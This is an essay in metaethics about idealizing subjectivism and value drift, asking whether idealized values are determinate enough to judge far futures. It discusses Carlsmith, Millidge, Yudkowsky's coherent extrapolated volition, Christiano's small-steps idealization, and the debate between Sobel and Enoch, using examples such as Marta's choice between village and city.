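# The indeterminacy of idealized values and what it means for judging far futures

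## What idealized values are and why they are used to judge distant descendants

Idealized values, which some writers call extrapolated values, are the values a person or group would hold after some process that improves their information and reflection. The idea belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what claims about value are about and what makes them true, but people who think about the very long run also use it. A civilization that lasts a hundred thousand years may pass to descendants who care about things that nobody alive today cares about, and people's decisions now may make one such future more likely than another. The people making those decisions need some way to tell whether a *drifted future*, one run by descendants whose values have moved far from present ones, would be good.

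### How values drift

*Value drift* is any change in the values that guide a civilization over generations, whatever its cause. Some drift comes from persuasion and experience, which also change the values of individuals. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) describes three forms that such change takes in individuals. A meat-eater who comes to think that animals matter morally replaces one value with another. Someone who prizes courage may come to prize compassion as well. A person who took honesty to mean not telling lies may refine the idea until it also covers misleading people with true statements. Drift can also happen by accident, as when a lost war or a charismatic founder sends a culture one way rather than another. Selection causes drift too, because groups whose values help them to grow and spread leave more successors than other groups.

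Selection is especially worrying because it can change which values prevail without persuading anyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the pessimistic case in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* On this view, competition rewards power, which is different from goodness, so agents who trade some goodness for power gain an advantage. Consciousness, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak could then disappear. The most extreme example is what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, held by agents who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such agents would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A rival who wanted the galaxy for some purpose could not copy them without giving up that purpose. Carlsmith leaves open how realistic this possibility is.

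Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from biology. Plankton compete fiercely in an almost uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over, partly because when one becomes common, others benefit from specializing against it. Millidge argues that human kindness, anger at cheats and the sense of duty also arose from competition, as ways of sustaining cooperation, and that slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, mostly produces random drift. Millidge lists conditions the argument depends on, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, reputations and limited computing power. For example, an agent that could work out in every case whether stealing would benefit it would not need a rule against stealing. Millidge grants that future AI systems may fail several of these conditions.

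Predicting which values will win does not provide a standard for judging them. Even if Millidge is right that competition tends to produce cooperative descendants whom people today would recognize, their societies could still be cruel to outsiders.

### Why neither present nor future values will serve as judge

Present values are an unreliable standard for judging the drifted future, though the obvious test is to describe that future to people today and ask whether they like it. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* (2022), recalls the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's remark that common-sense ethics once endorsed slavery and the banning of homosexuality. A Roman who judged the present by Roman common sense would have condemned much that people now consider improvement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks which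 normal practices of today will horrify people later, and suggests keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A contributor to the discussion of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) argued, without assuming any moral truth, that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals.

The descendants' own approval is a poor alternative test of whether their world is good, because almost any population that shapes its own upbringing will approve of its world. Carlsmith's locusts would approve of theirs. A reader of Karnofsky's earlier essay *Future-proof ethics* made the point with the example of a conservative Christian born centuries ago, who might find today's society very sinful. The mere fact that later people disagree gives that Christian no reason to change their mind.

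The appearance of moral progress doesn't help much either. As another reader observed in reply to Karnofsky, history would look like progress even if a society's morals had wandered at random. In a random walk, the expected squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The remote past therefore tends to be far from present values and the recent past close to them, so the whole path looks like an approach to the present. Later descendants would see the same pattern and place our time among the unenlightened early stages. This does not prove that past moral change was random, but it does mean that a general feeling of having improved is poor evidence either way. A defender of progress has to point to something more specific, such as better information or the correction of a mistake in reasoning.

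Idealized present values are meant to keep the standard tied to what people value now, as in the first test, while allowing for that kind of correction. A medieval critic of lending at interest might well have dropped the objection after learning how loans work in a modern economy. If so, the later acceptance of such lending counts as an improvement by the critic's own standard, even though the critic would have opposed it at the time. A change that the critic would still reject after learning everything relevant counts as a loss.

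### Idealizing subjectivism

The general view behind this proposal is called *idealizing subjectivism*. It holds that something, X, is valuable relative to an agent A if and only if, and because, A would favour X after idealization. "Favour" covers attitudes such as desiring, endorsing and caring about. "Idealization" means improving A's actual attitudes in some specified way, called an *idealization procedure*. "Relative to A" means that X gives A reasons to act, but not necessarily anyone else. On this view, a future F is better than a future G relative to A if and only if, and because, A would prefer F to G after idealization.

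The word "because" in this definition distinguishes subjectivism from realism. A realist about value, who thinks that things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, could accept the rest of the definition and add that ideal reflection detects goodness as an accurate thermometer detects heat. A subjectivist thinks the idealized attitude makes X valuable. If two people reflect carefully and reach opposite conclusions, the realist can say that at least one of them has missed something, while the subjectivist has no independent fact against which to judge their conclusions.

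The oldest versions idealize a person's information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces them to John Stuart Mill's test, by which the better of two options is the one that people fully acquainted with both prefer, and counts Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the later adherents. Sobel uses examples to show why information matters. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it and feels no desire for it. Brandt asked which desires would survive vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton's version is an *ideal-advisor* theory: a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. The shift to advice matters because the two selves can need different things. A lost hiker's fully informed self knows the way out of the forest and has no use for a map,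 but would want the lost hiker to have one.

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, extends the idea from one person's good to value in general. Lewis defines values as exactly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis treats who "we" are as a further question, and the answer matters a great deal for judging far futures. If "we" includes remote descendants, drift in their values can change the standard used to assess that drift. The standard stays fixed if "we" means people with roughly present dispositions, even as descendants come to differ from them. Lewis denies that different things would have been values had we been differently disposed, but concedes that the theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this.

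In the 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asks why we should improve on actual attitudes if attitudes are what make things valuable. Changing a watch's battery makes sense, in Enoch's example, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could need improving. Sobel replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. Cleaning the palate between samples and varying their order helps the taster learn what each flavour is really like, and this makes sense without supposing that some flavour is best independently of the taster's liking. Sobel is writing about a person's own well-being but thinks the point also applies to reasons for action, which is the form that judgments about far futures need. The reply seems sound as a defence of better information. It gives less support to other improvements that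 theorists propose, such as more empathy, more time to think or a better character, and these add to the number of rival procedures.

Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* includes several of these further improvements and applies them to humanity as a whole. He proposed it as the goal for a superintelligent AI because he concluded that no programmer has the wisdom or the authority to write moral commandments for everyone else. The AI would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew more would ask for B. Fred also wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, so the extrapolation drops that wish. Growing up together is included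 because people influence one another's values. The AI would then act where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one of 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky named three ways this could go badly, using terms he called ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there may be only a 30 per cent chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. If remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons no one today can follow, Yudkowsky thinks this is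 a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill their lives with them. Where spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should halt rather than guess. Yudkowsky also leaves open whether different reasonable starting definitions of the procedure would lead to the same endpoint.

Many accounts model the reflection on *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's name for a state in which particular judgments and general principles, each revised in light of the other, fit together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method, a person begins with considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. She looks for principles that would fit and explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she gives up or amends whichever she finds less convincing.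 To reach *narrow* equilibrium, she does little more than make her initial opinions consistent. *Wide* equilibrium requires her to weigh every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology. Any conviction is open to revision, so she may come to accept an outlook she once rejected. Nobody can finish this process, and Rawls treated it as an ideal to approach. In a 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the plan for AI as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species, which allows for more than one equilibrium.

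### Ignorance, indeterminacy and disagreement

Marta is about to retire and has to choose between a flat in the city and a house in a village. She wonders which she would prefer if she knew both lives well and had thought the matter through.

Perhaps every sensible way of informing herself would lead her to choose the village, but she doesn't know this because she hasn't tried any of them yet. Her problem is then ignorance of an answer that exists. A long visit would give her evidence about that answer, and in the meantime she can put a probability on it.

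But perhaps a year in the village followed by a year in the city would make her firmly prefer the village, while the same two years in reverse would make her firmly prefer the city, and nothing in the facts or her present attitudes makes either order the right one. Each preference is then an *admissible idealization*, meaning that nothing rules it out as a standard for her, and her idealized preference is *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact settles it. A perfect simulation of her mind would show her which order leads to which preference, but there would still be no answer to what she would prefer on reflection, independent of the order.

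Suppose her husband Paul would choose the city no matter how he reflected, and she would choose the village no matter how she reflected. Each then has a definite idealized preference, but the two conflict. More facts about either person would not change that, so the couple needs a compromise or a way of taking turns.

Ignorance and indeterminacy can feel the same, since Marta hesitates in both cases. Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers both. The wish for a banana may depend on a truly random event, on a fixed fact that nobody knows, or on a calculation too long to carry out, and in the last two cases there is an answer to find. Ammann separates ignorance from indeterminacy with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious and may grow into either a pacifist or a believer in a strong state that keeps the peace by force. An observer may not know which, or the child's present inclinations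 may leave both paths open. Marta's case shows that indeterminacy does not require an open future, because both of her routes could be entirely predictable and there would still be no fact about which of them sets her standard.

Theories like Lewis's, on which a value is whatever would draw a certain response from us, face a further problem if we would not all respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence. Michael Smith (1989) hoped to avoid it in the case of morality by tying right action to principles of reason, such as the principle that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things equal. All rational creatures who reasoned by such principles would share the resulting desires. Smith accepts that the principles may turn out not to be valid, in which case the ordinary idea of rightness would need revising. People's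 present disagreements are weak evidence about whether their values would converge on reflection. In the forum discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms*, one participant denied that all human values would converge in this way. Another replied that Catholicism would not survive reflection, so a Catholic and a hedonist who disagree sharply now might end up agreeing.

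Ignorance about idealized values would make our judgments about far futures uncertain, and disagreement would make them relative to whoever judges. Indeterminacy could mean that, for some pairs of futures, there is no fact about which is better. This follows if one future can be better than another relative to us only because we would prefer it after idealization, and if nothing settles which of several idealizations is ours when they rank the two futures differently. In such a case, someone who works to prevent a drift in values, believing the result would be worse, would be neither right nor wrong.

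The inference holds only where the idealizations differ. Marta's two possible selves disagree about whether to live in a village or a city, but both would turn down a house beside a landfill. Supervaluation, a method from philosophy, counts such unanimous verdicts as true. How much of the far future can be judged this way depends on how widely the results of reflection diverge, and on which questions.

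## Why no idealization procedure is privileged

Marta tried out town and country in two ways, which left her with two preferences and no fact about which was her standard. A procedure that ran longer than two years, or was better in some other way, might have given a single answer, but that would help only if the procedure were *privileged*. Something would have to make its output her standard, while the outputs of rival procedures remained mere facts about what she might have become. Carlsmith, who has treated idealizing subjectivism as a best guess about the nature of value, looks for that something in three places: facts independent of the person's attitudes, her actual attitudes, and the attitudes she would have after idealization. He finds serious problems with all three.

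### What a procedure has to do

Idealization would be easy for an agent whose goal was written in one fixed place in its code, such as a robot programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. An engineer could make the robot more intelligent and better informed without changing that code, and could check after each upgrade that the goal was still there. But an engineer who can read the goal doesn't need idealization to find out what it is. People have no such code. Their beliefs, habits, desires and principles are tangled together, and the subjectivist hopes that idealization will turn them into something that serves the same role as the robot's goal. On this view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so it is no use requiring the procedure to leave them unchanged.

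The difficulty is easy to miss in some familiar examples because they involve only mistakes of fact. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is a machine without feelings, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Giovanni, by contrast, holds three conflicting views. He thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up at least one of these views, and he may already know every relevant fact.

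Carlsmith imagines a person with full information as a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose this successor shows his original self the world the successor likes best, in which light bounces among tiny mirrored machines. The machines are computing something for which the original has no concept. The successor says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original knows that he would agree if his mind were enlarged in the same way. But he still doesn't know whether his successor has found something precious or has become a stranger who started out as him.

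The same doubt arises without galactic brains. Suppose a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She may consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content, as when a hypnotic speaker can persuade an audience of anything. By this test the novel isn't brainwashing, since a different story would not have had the same effect. Yet few people regard love of one's home town as brainwashing, and the test seems to classify it that way, because most people would have become attached to another town if they had grown up there.

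### Facts without attitudes

Full information may leave a person with much the same conflicts among her values, even though it looks like the most neutral way to fix a procedure. Someone who knows everything need not put off a decision for fear of missing something. But philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that facts alone cannot determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If they are right, even knowing all the facts will not resolve her conflicts.

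Two people trying to reach reflective equilibrium about the far future might both be attracted to the view that one future is better than another whenever it contains more total happiness. Both would also see that this view favours a large enough population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one whose members flourish. One might keep the view because it is simple, while the other amends it because this result seems absurd. They could agree on every fact about both populations and still disagree about how much simplicity should count against intuition.

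Standards of reasoning that succeed in physics or mathematics, where people can find out which ones work, don't automatically apply to ethics. If simple theories have tended to be true in science, that is a reason to prefer simple theories there. It is a reason to prefer them in ethics only if ethics also has an independent truth that simple theories tend to match, which the subjectivist denies. Some writers imagine giving the question to a group, such as a thousand copies of a person who argue, bet and vote, or a "moral parliament" in which delegates represent different outlooks. Somebody still has to choose the voting rule, and different rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

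Full information also raises the question of whose values the idealized being would have. Someone deciding whether to put down an old dog would hardly consult the vastly more intelligent being that engineers could build out of the dog. Carlsmith presents this as an uneasy feeling rather than a precise objection, but it suggests that adding knowledge to a creature is not enough to make the resulting being an authority on what the creature values.

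### Enoch, Sobel and the reason for idealizing

If the facts do not single out a procedure, the reason for idealizing might. Enoch's "Why Idealize?" argues that subjectivists have no such reason. His watch example is one step in a longer argument, which Sobel sets out. Enoch thinks that subjectivists have a natural reason to give authority to actual desires, but that a theory built on actual desires gives hopeless answers about what is good for people. Idealized desires give better answers, but Enoch thinks that choosing them for that reason is just patching the theory until it fits. Subjectivists could instead point out, as Lewis did, that people try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch replies that people do this because they implicitly believe in independent values and want to track them. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly sets out to revise ordinary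 thinking about value is in a better position.

Sobel's main reply is that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for something else. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants the marriage as she imagines it, which is not the marriage she would get. Idealization provides what Henry Sidgwick called a perfect forecast, including how an option would feel, so that any resulting desire is for the option as it really is. Sobel also denies that actual desires have special authority for a subjectivist. He remarks that a person would be odd to refuse to ask the locals about restaurants for fear that the desires she formed in response would be alien to her. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he returned to the fact that philosophers who ground value in our responses rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some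 of them.

Whether idealized values are determinate depends partly on who is right. If reflection tracks independent values, the best procedure is the one that tracks them most reliably. When two procedures rank a pair of futures differently, at least one ranking is wrong, and if the independent values are definite, our only problem is that we don't know the correct ranking. But someone could accept Enoch's criticism of idealization and also believe that there are no independent values. That person is left with actual desires, which conflict with one another and often rest on errors, and few people have any settled desire about the year 100,000.

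If Sobel is right, subjectivists can idealize without believing in independent values, but requiring an accurate forecast settles only some of the differences between procedures. It rules out a procedure that misleads Marta about village life, but leaves open which of his beliefs Giovanni should drop. The altruist could have a perfect forecast of life as an egoist and still be unsure whether the person she would become after reading it is an authority on what she values now.

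Arthur Ripstein, another critic of idealized desires, argued that with so many possible procedures, nobody can choose among them without looking at their results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard. Sobel answers that we can choose by aiming for an accurate forecast, as we do in a blind tasting of ice cream, where nobody knows which flavour will win. This answer seems right for that case, but it is harder to apply to procedures that are equally accurate and differ in how they settle conflicts between desires.

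Even a perfect forecast may be impossible. Sobel pointed out in earlier work that nobody could experience each of her possible first kisses as a first kiss, because after one, the others would no longer be first. Futures in which values have drifted probably make the problem worse. To know what life is like for descendants with very different concerns, a person might have to take on those concerns, and she might not be able to keep her own intact for comparison. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in a talk on the debate that both critics and defenders had failed to see that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. Informing a desire and settling a conflict between desires are at least two separate roles.

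In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen offers a different answer to Enoch from Sobel's, which Kauppinen thinks covers at best one aspect of what is good for a person and cannot be extended to moral or aesthetic value. On Kauppinen's account, people who act on their first reactions run into what they themselves consider trouble, such as quarrels, illness or garish wallpaper, so they learn to discount some reactions and defer to others. The ideal standpoint for a given kind of problem is the one that most reliably avoids it. For moral problems, Kauppinen tentatively suggests the standpoint of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator, since people who adopt it can get along. For matters of taste, it is that of an experienced and unprejudiced critic. Kauppinen accepts that ideal critics may differ about taste, perhaps because one is young and another old, and that there may then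 be several ideal standpoints.

This account handles the egoist novel better than full information does. Egoism tends to produce the quarrels that moral reflection is meant to prevent, so the converted reader doesn't occupy the ideal moral standpoint, however much she knows. But the account assumes that the purpose of moral judgement is to help people with competing goals live together. We don't have to live with people a hundred thousand years from now, so it is unclear how much we can learn from that purpose about the standpoint from which to judge their world. And insofar as we judge a distant world by its beauty or interest, Kauppinen already allows for several standpoints.

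### Actual attitudes

Kauppinen's account begins with what people already want, and a subjectivist could let those wants determine the idealization procedure directly. On this view, reflection should be calm rather than passionate, and should aim at consistency, because the person whose values are in question trusts calm and cares about consistency. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also relies partly on present wants, since it refers to the people "we wished we were".

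People are as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Someone may trust long solitary thought in one mood and argument with friends in another. Telling her to use the best method doesn't help, because she is unsure which method is best. This would be ordinary ignorance if she were already carrying out a definite plan for working out her values, as defenders of idealization sometimes assume, but few people have an explicit plan, and an implicit one is hard to identify. Carlsmith imagines that Bob would set up his reflection differently depending on the weather, his breakfast or the books he had read, and that the same accidents would affect his answer if someone asked which set-up best represented his real plan. There is a fact about what Bob would choose in each exact situation, but calling one of those choices his plan and the rest noise is an interpretation that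 his dispositions don't settle.

It is also unclear why attitudes about procedure should outrank other attitudes. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't want this. Most idealizers would keep the wish and remove the cruel desire, and most of us would be glad. But both desires are Harriet's, and subjectivism alone doesn't explain why the one about her other desires should take priority. Similarly, if a person values consistency, loyalty and adventure, we need a further reason to let consistency eliminate the other two. Carlsmith thinks there is more to say in favor of consistency but doesn't try to make the case.

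The most serious problem with letting people's present attitudes settle which procedure has authority is that those attitudes become infallible. Suppose someone endorses a method of reflection and then learns that it would lead her to stop caring about her friends. She might reasonably take this as evidence against the method. But if the method gets its authority from her current endorsement, she can't reason this way, and her friendships turn out not to matter. Likewise, a sect that valued obedience to its scripture above inquiry would be right, relative to itself, to count any future without the scripture as a loss, even if it had accepted the scripture only because of a forgery. The objection that its members would choose another method if they knew more already relies on what they would think after some idealization.

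### Idealized attitudes and the regress of checks

Using a person's idealized attitudes to choose the idealization procedure is circular, because we already need a procedure to idealize her. A subjectivist might try to turn this circularity into a test by requiring a procedure that *ratifies itself*, meaning that the person who comes out of it approves of having used it. This does exclude some procedures, such as one that leaves people bitterly regretting what happened to them.

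Requiring that a person approve, in hindsight, of the process that shaped her values excludes far too few processes. A cult's new member usually approves of her conversion, since it gave her the values by which she now judges it. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could approve of the brainwashing, because without it there would be fewer paperclips. The novel that turns its readers into egoists passes for the same reason. So does the policy of never opening it, because an altruist who avoids the book will be glad that she stayed an altruist. Reading the novel and avoiding it lead to opposite values, yet both pass, so this test gives no reason to prefer either. Judging a future by whether our descendants approve of their own world has the same weakness.

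A person might instead hope to catch such errors by adding independent checks. She could have ten copies of herself think for a thousand years, with no copy taking a step in reasoning until ten further copies have examined that step for a thousand years and agreed. Carlsmith asks of a similar proposal why there should not be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers to supervise the first. Every check is also reasoning that could go wrong. In practice people stop when further checking isn't worth the effort, which is sensible if they only want a better judgement than the one they have. The subjectivist needs more from the final result, because it is supposed to *make* things valuable. It is hard to see why a process should have that power if a more thorough one would have overturned its result.

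There may be an answer even though every stopping point could be improved. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reach 1, but 1 is their limit. Repeated checking might similarly settle on a verdict that no extra copies or centuries would change. The verdict might also flip back and forth forever. Even if it settled, adding checkers of a different kind, or giving them other rules for resolving disputes, could lead to a different limit. Whether reflection converges is partly an empirical question. If it doesn't, the regress leaves several results, and nothing rules out any of them as an admissible idealization.

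### Small steps

The most promising reply is that people could idealize themselves in small steps, with people at each stage approving the next, rather than describe the ideal process in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested this in response to Carlsmith. The early steps can be ordinary. A person struggling with a philosophical problem while cold and exhausted should get warm and sleep before she tries again. Similarly, a civilization busy averting catastrophe could first make itself safe from extinction and destructive conflict. Its members would then be better placed than we are to decide how to go on.

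In 2012, Christiano worked out a related idea called *indirect normativity*. It would define an AI's goal indirectly, as whatever a simulated person eventually specified after receiving vast computing power and as much time as needed to think. That person could bring a whole civilization into the deliberation, and so would not have to foresee how the later stages should work.

The small-steps approach avoids several of the difficulties above. It rules out brainwashing that the person would approve of only afterwards, because she must approve each step before she takes it. Her present views about method matter, but later stages can revise them. She also doesn't need an endless hierarchy of checkers, only enough confidence that the next stage will judge better than she does.

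Yet the chain can branch, because at some point the altruist may be equally willing to spend the next year with a reading list that includes the novel or with one that leaves it out. If ten stages each offer two acceptable steps, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes. Many may lead to the same place, depending partly on how much the order of the steps matters, but the requirement of approval permits them all. Christiano concedes that even the simplest of these choices involve value judgements, because a human being is not a single coherent agent and different processes could balance her conflicting desires differently. In a group, early steps can also change who has power over later ones.

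A chain can lead somewhere unacceptable even if it never branches. Imagine a woman who cares equally about achievement and tranquillity. She accepts a change that will sharpen her thinking but shift the balance one percentage point towards achievement. After forty such changes, the balance is 90 to 10. She approved each change at the time, but her original self might have been appalled by the result. She could guard against this by requiring that her original self approve every step. But then she would have to stop once the changes became too strange for her original self to assess, long before she became anything like the galaxy-sized successor. Requiring approval only from the previous stage can yield different values from requiring it from the original self, and her present attitudes may not favour either rule.

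Small steps therefore remove some of the indeterminacy and postpone the rest. They exclude the cruder ways of rewriting a mind and identify a few early improvements that almost anyone would accept. Christiano himself expects the method to lose much of its value once those first steps have fixed the most urgent and obvious problems, leaving hard questions about which further idealizations are best.

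Value drift can also happen through a series of approved steps, which creates a further problem for judging drifted futures. Each generation may approve of how it raises the next, and after a thousand generations the descendants may care about nothing the first generation cared about. If approval at each step were enough, this drift would count as idealization, and the first generation would have no grounds for complaint. Christiano's steps are meant to differ from ordinary history by taking place in safety and aiming at better judgement, so someone must decide which influences spoil a step. War and hunger clearly do, but it is harder to say whether a charismatic teacher, a new religion or a persuasive novel does. Two equally careful generations could classify these influences differently and set their descendants on different paths.

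## How the order of experience and argument changes the endpoint

Two generations could agree completely about how to reflect, read the same books and live through the same events, yet end up with different values because they met the books and events in a different order. Reflection is *path dependent* when its endpoint depends on the order in which a person meets experiences, facts or arguments. Marta's two years in the village and the city were a simple case.

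Path dependence doesn't require any mistake about the facts. Suppose Ines finds three claims about distant futures convincing. The first is that a world whose people never form friendships would be worse than an equally happy world whose people do. The second is that one world is worse than another with the same population only if somebody in it is worse off. The third is that equally happy people are equally well off. These can't all be true, because the second and third together imply that the friendless world is no worse. Ines considers the claims one at a time and keeps each one unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted, so she always rejects whichever comes last. In four of the six possible orders, she still thinks that the loss of friendship would make the future worse, and in the other two she doesn't. She keeps two of her three claims every time, so no order preserves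 more of her original outlook than another.

Her rule is crude, and she would do better to compare the three claims and drop the least convincing. The order would then be irrelevant if it didn't affect her confidence in each claim. But she may have spent years applying the second claim to other problems before she thought about friendship, and by then it might seem too well established to give up. If she had started with friendship, the second claim might have looked like a hasty generalization.

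### Vivid facts and remembered lives

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected to Brandt's test of vivid exposure to the facts, which seems to leave less room for accidents of this kind. He argued that the same facts can be represented vividly in different ways, and that these can produce different desires. For example, a person could learn about a future with a trillion contented people and a million tortured people by watching the contented people's cities from above or by spending an hour in one of the torture cells. Neither experience need contain anything false. She might try to be fair by giving every life one second of attention, which would take more than 31,000 years for the contented people and less than twelve days for the tortured. But whether attention should be divided this way is an ethical question, and her feelings might also depend on whether the twelve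 days came first or last.

Velleman also pointed out that no actual person could know everything unless her mind first changed a great deal, and many different changes would make it possible. Engineers might enlarge her memory, for instance, or her imagination, and the two resulting people could want different things. The phrase "what she would want if she knew everything" could refer to what either of them wants.

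In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994), who later defended idealization against Enoch, argued that defining a person's well-being by her fully informed preferences was unworkable. His argument rests on the claims that some lives can be properly judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

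The simplest way to sample many lives would be to live them one after another and remember them all. But a person's memories of earlier lives would affect how she experiences later ones. A woman who remembers a career as a concert pianist won't find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village, and she can't feel a villager's dread during a war if she remembers from an earlier life how the war ended. A different order would therefore give her different evidence, and even ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders.

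Sobel considered a remedy in which the person forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This stops earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones, but she still has to compare them all afterwards. Suddenly remembering a life of religious devotion may be very unlike living it, especially for someone who now also remembers a life as a sceptic, so she may be unable to appreciate what some of the lives were like to live. Sobel also suggested that the process might drive her insane. We could require her to remain sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane through it would be too unlike the original person to set a standard for her.

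Sobel also objects that the result of idealization may depend on where it starts. People's outlooks change as they age, so Marta idealized at twenty might give different advice from Marta idealized at sixty. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and combining the advice requires some way to weigh the two Martas' preferences against each other.

### Can a judge stay outside the lives?

Some order effects look like errors that an ideal judge could correct. The essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks whether Sobel's objections to ideal-advisor theories such as Railton's also apply to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. In reply, Yudkowsky noted that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. This could make Marta's preference depend on where she lived last. Suppose she values the quiet of the village at 10 and the company of the city at 12,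 and counts losses double. If she lives in the village, moving would bring a gain of 12 and a loss that feels like 20, so she stays. If she lives in the city, moving would bring a gain of 10 and a loss that feels like 24, so she stays there too.

Yudkowsky proposed that an idealized self should evaluate outcomes rather than changes. Marta would then compare 12 with 10 and choose the city, wherever she had lived last. This improvement shows that a difference between two routes doesn't automatically produce two admissible idealizations. But it works because the values of 10 and 12 stay fixed. If Marta learned to value quiet at 15 during a year in the village, she would prefer the village after one route and the city after the other, even without the bias against losses.

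Yudkowsky also doubted that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he didn't regard that as a reason to give him heroin now. He preferred to use something like his present values to judge a model of each possible life, which would avoid both the sequence of lives and the forgetting. He acknowledged that this leaves open how those values should take account of desires he would acquire later. If a person's present values are unsettled, they may not give a definite answer.

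*Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, replies differently. It takes the argument to depend on the premise that an ideal judge must never err. A very reliable judge can still have imperfect memories and sometimes contradict herself, as people do when they compare holidays or jobs. The reply works well if the judge is estimating something that already has a definite value, such as how pleasant each life felt. We might then expect judges who could replay the same experiences to agree about most of them. But a subjectivist wants to know which life a person would prefer, and that person may care about more than pleasure. Two of her idealized selves could prefer different lives without either having measured anything wrongly.

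Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions whether there could be a single judge. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains that choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change someone's tastes, whereas choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an adviser would have to be able to take on either character completely. Rosati thinks that an adviser who could do this would have no independent personality from which to prefer one life to the other.

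Norlin thinks Rosati shows this adviser to be hard to imagine, but not impossible. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) also resisted her conclusions, arguing that a good enough memory would let someone appreciate conflicting points of view. That seems plausible for moderately different lives, since adults can remember their adolescent passions and judge them fairly. It is less clear for descendants who have lost most present human concerns and gained others. Even if one mind could remember both worlds perfectly, it would still need preferences of its own to rank them.

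Norlin suggests weakening the requirement of full information to everything a person is *capable* of knowing, which Rosati might accept. But what a person can come to know may depend on what she has already experienced. If years of sympathetic attention destroy her ability to grasp the obtuse life, and years of obtuseness destroy her ability to grasp the sympathetic one, then either route gives her all the information she can still take in. The weaker requirement then makes the ideal judge easier to imagine, but it allows the same person to have more than one ideal judge.

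### Greenie's many ideal selves

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that idealization can multiply a person's options as well as reduce them. Learning that a glass contains petrol instead of gin removes a reason to drink from it, but learning what pineapple tastes like can add a reason to eat it. Idealization can likewise give a person reasons to choose many careers and ways of life they have never considered.

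Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, rich experiences and close relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might satisfy these desires about equally well as a marine biologist, a conservationist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology, but also as an eco-terrorist. Planning attacks on power stations could occupy her mind, her fellow terrorists could become close friends, and the cause could give her a strong sense of purpose. Someone who believes in values independent of desire can rule out this life because it harms others, but a subjectivist can appeal to that harm only if something in Greenie's own attitudes counts against it.

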